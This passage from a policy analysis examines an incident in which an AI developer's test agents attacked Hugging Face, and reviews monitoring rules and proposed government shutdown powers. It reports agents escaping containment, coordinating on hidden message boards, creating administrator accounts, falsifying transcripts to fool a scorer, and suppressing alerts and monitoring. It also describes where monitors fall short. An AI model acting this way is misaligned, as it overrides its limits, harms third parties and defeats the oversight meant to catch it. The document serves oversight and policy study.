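Outside critics disagree about whether to emphasize OpenAI's response or its containment of the agents. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the response, but also asks why OpenAI had not isolated the agents properly. Security specialist Jake Williams, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, called the incident a failure of control, because agents that could do these things were not fully contained. Both are partly right, since better isolation might have prevented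 the first escape in May, but after that, OpenAI's staff had the information they needed to stop the agents.

### The restart of 7 July

Staff responded quickly on 5 July. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. Over the next day they blocked the known route to administrator control and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect.

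These repairs dealt with the service but did not change the agents' behaviour. Nobody had made the restart conditional on showing that agents could no longer reach the internet or contact each other, and the leaders who didn't know about the message board had no reason to demand such a test. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart and had a new message board 16 hours later.

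According to METR, OpenAI also restarted on a large scale, launching tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on 8 July. If OpenAI had started with 100 agents, only a few would have misbehaved, assuming the same rate as in the full test. A monitor that read every run would have found the problem, but someone reading a small sample could easily have missed it. A staged restart would therefore have helped only if OpenAI had also watched for the behaviour it had already seen in May and June.

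### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of its models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. Its least restricted agents therefore had less supervision than the ones that helped its staff write code.

The agents wrote plenty that could have alerted a monitor. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered the benefits of going ahead. Others refused to take part and wrote down why. At one point an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Someone checking the tests once a day would have been much too slow to intervene in that exchange.

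OpenAI did not stop the attack. METR found that activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. The alert that finally reached OpenAI's staff a week later concerned an intrusion into the company's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not broken into those systems, OpenAI might have learned of its involvement only from Hugging Face.

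### How the two companies found the source

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It uses AI models to sort through security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. This let it reconstruct the attack in hours, which it says would normally take days.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Tom's Hardware reported that the models were Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier version of Opus. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency. An automatic limit that is only a nuisance in routine work can delay responders during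 an attack, when they have little time.

Hugging Face had little time to respond. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that the agents went from their first foothold to administrator control of several groups of its servers in under 13 hours. This happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that its weekend cover had been slower. The Wall Street Journal reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

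When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 20 July OpenAI wrote again, because its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and if they had compared it on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner, although OpenAI had no particular reason to suspect itself that day.

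Much of the press criticism concerned this delay. Tom's Hardware put it at roughly ten days, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. The dates support Forlini's criticism, because more than eight of the nine days between the breach and the discovery passed before OpenAI received an alert. Its investigators then took between 12 and 36 hours to find the connection, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. The phrase "took ten days to tell" could suggest that OpenAI knew and kept quiet, but the published record doesn't show that.

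OpenAI was less forthcoming about another incident. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

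### Stopping the agents

On 19 July the alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. Part of that time went on establishing which test was responsible. Meanwhile the agents kept working:

- At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.
- At 15:59 they gained full control of one of the machines underlying the tests.
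- At 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

Stopping everything took much longer. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more version, which it had missed because little work used it. A company can't stop every copy of a model quickly unless it has a complete list of where the copies are running.

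### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since rewritten its procedure for monitoring and escalation. The main steps, as OpenAI described them in August, are:

| Step | New procedure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity | How long the monitor takes to notice |
| Paging | The most severe alerts page staff at any hour | Which alerts count as most severe |
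| Pause | OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | How long the pause takes to reach every agent |
| No answer | OpenAI is building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds | How long the system will wait |

The last step gives OpenAI a default action when someone misses a page. The company is also developing a tool that can find and halt all tests of a given kind at once. In the long term, the company wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

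If staff had received the alert within 30 minutes on 19 July and paused the tests 30 minutes later, the pause would have begun by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. The pause would have helped only if it had taken effect promptly, and OpenAI did not yet have a tool to make that happen.

The rule also changes what staff have to decide. On 27 June they decided that a real alert was not serious enough to stop the test. Under the new rule, the test can continue only if the alert is false. However, the rule applies only to severe alerts, and somebody might reasonably rate the June alert as minor, because it came from a tool that detected agents scanning the internal network during a test of hacking. If OpenAI applies its promised severity scale as written, staff who found a message board like the one in June would have to escalate it, because unauthorised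 coordination between agents is one of the triggers.

### Would today's monitors have caught it?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitors had been running, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. A day would have been more than enough time to respond, since the new procedure allows an hour from the monitor's alert to the decision to pause, and even the slow response of 19 July took less than six hours to begin stopping the tests.

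The claim is plausible because so many agents took part and wrote about it openly. METR found that more than 50 had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. Suppose a monitor caught only one in ten of the agents taking part. The chance that it would miss all 50 is:

**0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%**

The real chance of missing them all would be higher if the misses had a common cause, but the monitor did not need to be very accurate to catch at least one.

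OpenAI's evidence for the claim is weaker than it sounds. The company used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, then judged them on the same incident. The result shows that the monitors can now recognise the July attack, but not how they would have performed with only what OpenAI knew at the beginning of July, or how they will perform on an attack that looks different.

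The monitors also depend on accurate records. The agents tried to disguise what they had done because they mistakenly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read their transcripts. METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Agents that tried to deceive the monitors, and not just the scorer, might be more successful.

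OpenAI has not said how often the monitors would page staff by mistake. A monitor that paged them about every test would also have caught this attack. Suppose OpenAI tests 30,000 agents in an ordinary week and none misbehaves. If the monitor wrongly pages staff about one agent in 1,000, they will receive 30 false pages, and each one they can't dismiss within half an hour will pause a test. At one in 100, they will receive 300. Too many false pages would cause alarm fatigue, and they are especially likely in tests of hacking, where permitted actions look much like forbidden ones.

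The claim would be easier to judge with two figures, the number of false pages in a normal week of testing and the share of attacks detected, counting only attacks that OpenAI had not used to improve the monitors. Even good figures would not show whether people would act on a page, since on 27 June staff had a genuine alert and let the test continue.

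## Legal power to demand supervision and to order a shutdown

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule itself and could withdraw it at any time. A law can bind a company more firmly by requiring it to supervise its systems or report incidents, or by letting officials order it to stop. By December 2026, the EU, California and New York had passed laws on supervision and reporting, though some main provisions had not yet taken effect. The EU also had some power to take AI systems off the market, while in the United States a power specifically for stopping AI systems had only been proposed.

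A government without such a power can go to court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. A court order could change how OpenAI runs its tests for years, but Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, which lasted about two days.

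### Duties to supervise

The EU's AI Act sets detailed supervision duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as programs that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life.

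Overseers often have no power to change anything, as with Ofqual's advisory group, and such an overseer would not satisfy Article 26. But the Act doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. A company might still comply if its reviewer was trained and had full authority but approved almost everything. Ben Green proposes a stricter rule, under which an agency would have to show that its oversight works before using an algorithm.

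Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards were late. The postponed duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72, and Article 73 on reporting incidents, kept their original date. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the two articles will apply to few systems until those rules take effect.

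Even then, the high-risk rules will generally not cover a bank's trading program or the coding agents inside an AI company. Separate rules cover the developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, which commits them to assess the most serious risks from their models, keep watching for those risks and report serious incidents.

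California's *SB 53* covers developers of the most advanced models. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office describes its requirements, in force since 1 January 2026, as largely about public reporting of what the systems can do, their risks and any safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework every year. In addition, the law requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, and the state receives these assessments in confidence. Each company writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise a company for breaking its framework but not for promising too little in it.

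New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Neither state specifies how many of its agents a company must monitor or how quickly somebody must look at an alert.

### How quickly companies must report

The reporting deadlines range from one to 15 days. The table's last column counts the main deadline from 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' message board. The agents broke into Hugging Face 14 days later, on 11 July.

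| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Report due, counting from 27 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk systems only; little practical effect before December 2027 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 12 July |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 for other harm | 2 July |
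| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat | 12 July |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | 30 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | 15 days | 12 July |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | 48 hours | 29 June |

A 15-day deadline would have expired on the second day of the attack, while a 48- or 72-hour deadline would have given officials a report more than ten days before the attack began. This comparison assumes that the deadline would have started running in June, but OpenAI's staff did not regard what they saw then as a serious incident, and most of these rules would not have required them to. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher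 risk of catastrophe. Shortening the deadline therefore achieves little unless the law also covers warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt.

Reports can't stop a fast incident. Knight Capital's losses built up in 45 minutes, and OpenAI's agents went from a first foothold to administrator control of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. SB 53's 24-hour reporting limit applies when an incident presents an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. A report within 24 hours may be early enough to warn hospitals about a dangerous model, but not to interrupt an agent that is copying records.

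Reports are more useful for connecting events that look unrelated. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence in July, and an office that received reports from both could have compared it. *California SB 53* (2025) similarly argues that timely reports let the government monitor, assess and respond to new dangers. But the law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state publishes only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, but other developers whose systems have the same fault may not learn about it in time.

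Congress has not created a national duty to report AI incidents. A Republican member introduced a bill to create one, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), on 25 June 2026, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan.

### Existing powers to stop a system

In the EU, national authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous high-risk AI system within 15 working days at most. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and to fine a company that refuses. These product-safety powers were designed for goods on sale, so they may not cover a model that a company is only testing internally. They also take days or weeks to use.

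In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export law, written for another purpose, against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its order on foreign nationals, which PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates to 12 June, led to a worldwide shutdown of both models. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), calls this use of the law awkward and presents it as a reason for a dedicated power. Officials are likely to use some legal power in an emergency, so Congress may really be choosing between a power with written limits and an improvised one.

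### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill, which has not become law, as H.R. 9917, with the same title and purpose as a draft on Lieu's website dated 13 July. This section describes the draft's provisions.

The bill would apply to companies that offer AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It covers only systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

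- stop a model from producing outputs
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

The draft bill directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move its work to a backup or earlier version. This is weaker than the description from Lieu's office, which says the bill would establish a graduated response, from slowing a system to shutting it down. The draft calls these measures "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used for their proposal. It also directs the Secretary to consider whether the measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

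The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a covered incident had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of these events would count if it happened outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
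- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the draft defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Once the Secretary issued an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check the company's compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The company could challenge the order, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

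| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The company carries out the order |
| Within 48 hours of the order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider; the order stays in force |
| Within 5 days of that request | The Secretary decides; silence counts as a refusal |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it |

A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. The larger fine would ruin a company that only just qualifies, with revenue of about $1.4 million a day. A company whose models bring in $100 million a day might prefer to pay the fine while arguing in court, although the government could also ask a judge to enforce the order.

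### Applying the bill to the July incident

The draft bill is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI announced its part in it. The drafters are therefore very unlikely to have had the attack in mind, though Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to it. The bill's text also fits the case badly.

The main obstacle is that the draft excludes structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill when they attacked Hugging Face. Government lawyers could reply that the test ended when the agents entered another company's servers. The draft's definition of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) slightly supports this argument, because it requires a controlled environment. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so the two sides could have spent days arguing about whether the Secretary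 had any authority.

The exclusion makes sense because testers need to provoke bad behaviour, and they would do so less if every success triggered a report and a possible shutdown. Congress could still protect their work by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

A company is covered only if it offers its technology to others. OpenAI would probably be covered because it sells access to other large models, even though an unreleased research model did most of the damage. A developer that kept all its strongest models for its own use would not be covered, even if its agents did the same thing.

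Timing would have been an obstacle even if the bill had clearly applied. The Secretary could order a stop only after an incident had occurred, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI's report to the government would have been due on 4 August, six days after it had shut down the last version of the model. The draft mentions "evidence of a credible risk" only as the trigger for the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare. If the same evidence also allowed the Secretary to order a mild measure, such as disconnecting a test from the internet, the warnings of May and June could have justified an order, provided someone had reported them.

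The draft's requirement that companies be able to shut a system down would probably have helped most. To prove it could stop a model, a company would need a complete list of running copies, which OpenAI lacked in July. But the draft requires companies only to maintain this ability, not to demonstrate it in drills.

In other cases the bill might apply too easily. Only one of the four kinds of incident requires harm. A coding agent that hides a failed test from its monitor has concealed an action, and one that cheats to pass the test has arguably pursued an unintended goal. OpenAI's monitor raised roughly 1,000 alerts about its coding agents in five months. If half of them had counted as incidents, the company would have had to send the government about three reports a day. Boone reports that Bonta's lawsuit also mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that it had found agents it used internally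 could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this in ordinary work, the bill would clearly cover it, though it might not cover the July attack.

### California's proposals

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a shutdown capability. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that Newsom revived the idea in an order to state agencies on 18 September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites as background several apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and agents working alone and together to defeat companies' security.

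The order started a study but did not create a kill switch. Newsom appointed four outside experts for the study. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists the ideas they would consider, including requiring companies to build an emergency shutoff and placing independent assessors inside the companies.

California published recommendations on 18 November that would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would also set minimum safety standards, instead of leaving them to the companies, and could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

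Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down, which goes further than the federal draft. It describes the state's own power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system. An official order would therefore be a last resort, which would reduce the risk of a mistaken shutdown but add delay, since officials would first have to learn that the company had refused.

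The panel also wants the state to consider choosing which auditor examines which company. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working with them. An auditor assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

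### Why Britain refused

In Britain, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government refused, and its Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). The main reason was that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available abroad or if someone developed a similar one there, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

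According to the Slovenian magazine Monitor, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agrees that one country's off switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI companies and infrastructure operators (*Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, 2026).

This is a good argument against relying on a British off switch, because an attacker abroad could keep using a model after British hospitals had lost access to it. The argument is weaker against a power limited to agents running in British data centres. It is weaker still in California, which is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the state's executive order. Officials who can give orders to the developer can stop a model everywhere, except for copies that other people have downloaded.

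The British government has since sought more power to supervise AI companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, proposed on 19 October, that is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent similar ones. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspections disrupt a service much less than a shutdown, but they need limits because inspectors would see trade secrets.

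### The dispute over government shutdowns

Supporters of letting governments order a shutdown argue that companies have a conflict of interest, because a shutdown costs them money while outsiders bear much of the harm from continuing. Officials don't have that conflict, and they answer to voters and courts. A government order can also bind several companies at once, which an incident commander inside one company can't do.

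Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The question was about what developers must be able to do, and someone could support that without wanting officials to have the power to order a shutdown. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that brakes are the reason cars can go fast, but someone could also accept that argument without wanting officials to have this power. Customers may well trust a developer more if it can stop its agents, but they might trust a service less if a politician could switch it off.

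Opponents worry that officials will make mistakes because they rely on the developer to tell them about the risks, as they did in the European exercises. The June order against Anthropic's models affected far more users than it targeted. A sudden shutdown can also do more damage than the incident itself. The federal draft requires an order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but not to the harm the shutdown would do to a hospital or power company that depends on the model.

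Officials could also misuse the power, for instance against a company that had criticised them. Trust between the state and federal governments is already low. California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (March 2026) allowed the state's information security chief to assess whether federal purchasing changes improperly restricted what agencies could buy. Newsom attacked President Trump by name in his announcement of the shutdown proposals, and many people expect Newsom to run for president. A company that received an order from a political opponent would have reason to suspect abuse, though none of this shows that either government would abuse a shutdown power.

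These objections are strongest when officials can act on vague grounds and no one independent reviews their decision soon afterwards. They are weaker when a company has plainly lost control of its system or refuses to stop it, because waiting for a full hearing could do far more harm than a short shutdown.

### Acting first and reviewing soon afterwards

A common compromise lets officials act immediately but gives the company a quick review. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the net harm that a stop would prevent, *c* the cost of a mistaken stop per day, and *t* the number of days before a review would end it. On average, the stop does more good than harm when:

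**p × H > (1 − p) × c × t**

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a mistaken shutdown costs the company and its customers $100 million a day. If the review takes seven days, the longest the federal draft allows for a request and an answer, the shutdown is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $6.3 billion of harm if the danger is real. If the review takes one day, that threshold falls to $900 million. Faster review makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence, provided the reviewers can recognise a mistake.

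In aviation, the FAA has long been able to suspend an airline's operating certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to dispute the emergency finding before the NTSB, the accident investigation board. The board must rule on that dispute within five days and can put the suspension on hold. It must decide the full appeal within 60 days.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the same limits of 48 hours and five days, but a company would send its request to the official who issued the order, and that official could refuse it by not answering. An independent board would be a better check. Its members would need to understand AI systems and be able to see confidential evidence at short notice.

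The draft also sets no expiry date for an order, and nor does the FAA when it grounds a whole type of aircraft. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020. The long grounding was justified because Boeing had to redesign the software and airlines had to retrain their pilots. A short expiry would be safer for AI, where officials have much less experience. The SEC, for example, can suspend trading in a share for no more than ten business days at a time. A shutdown order could likewise lapse after ten days unless the independent board extended it. Officials would then have to produce evidence to continue the shutdown, rather than the company having to prove that its model was safe.

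An emergency power is also useless if officials wait too long to use it. After the Lion Air crash in 2018, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the EU within two. The FAA waited until the third day, when it had satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the accidents.

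The FAA had certified the aircraft, employed its own engineers and routinely received accident data, yet still found the decision difficult. An official with a new power over AI would start with much less. Incident reports, audits and drills could help that official learn before an emergency, among other things, which copies of a model are running, who depends on them and how long a shutdown takes. Without these, the official would have to ask the developer whether its own model was dangerous enough to shut down.
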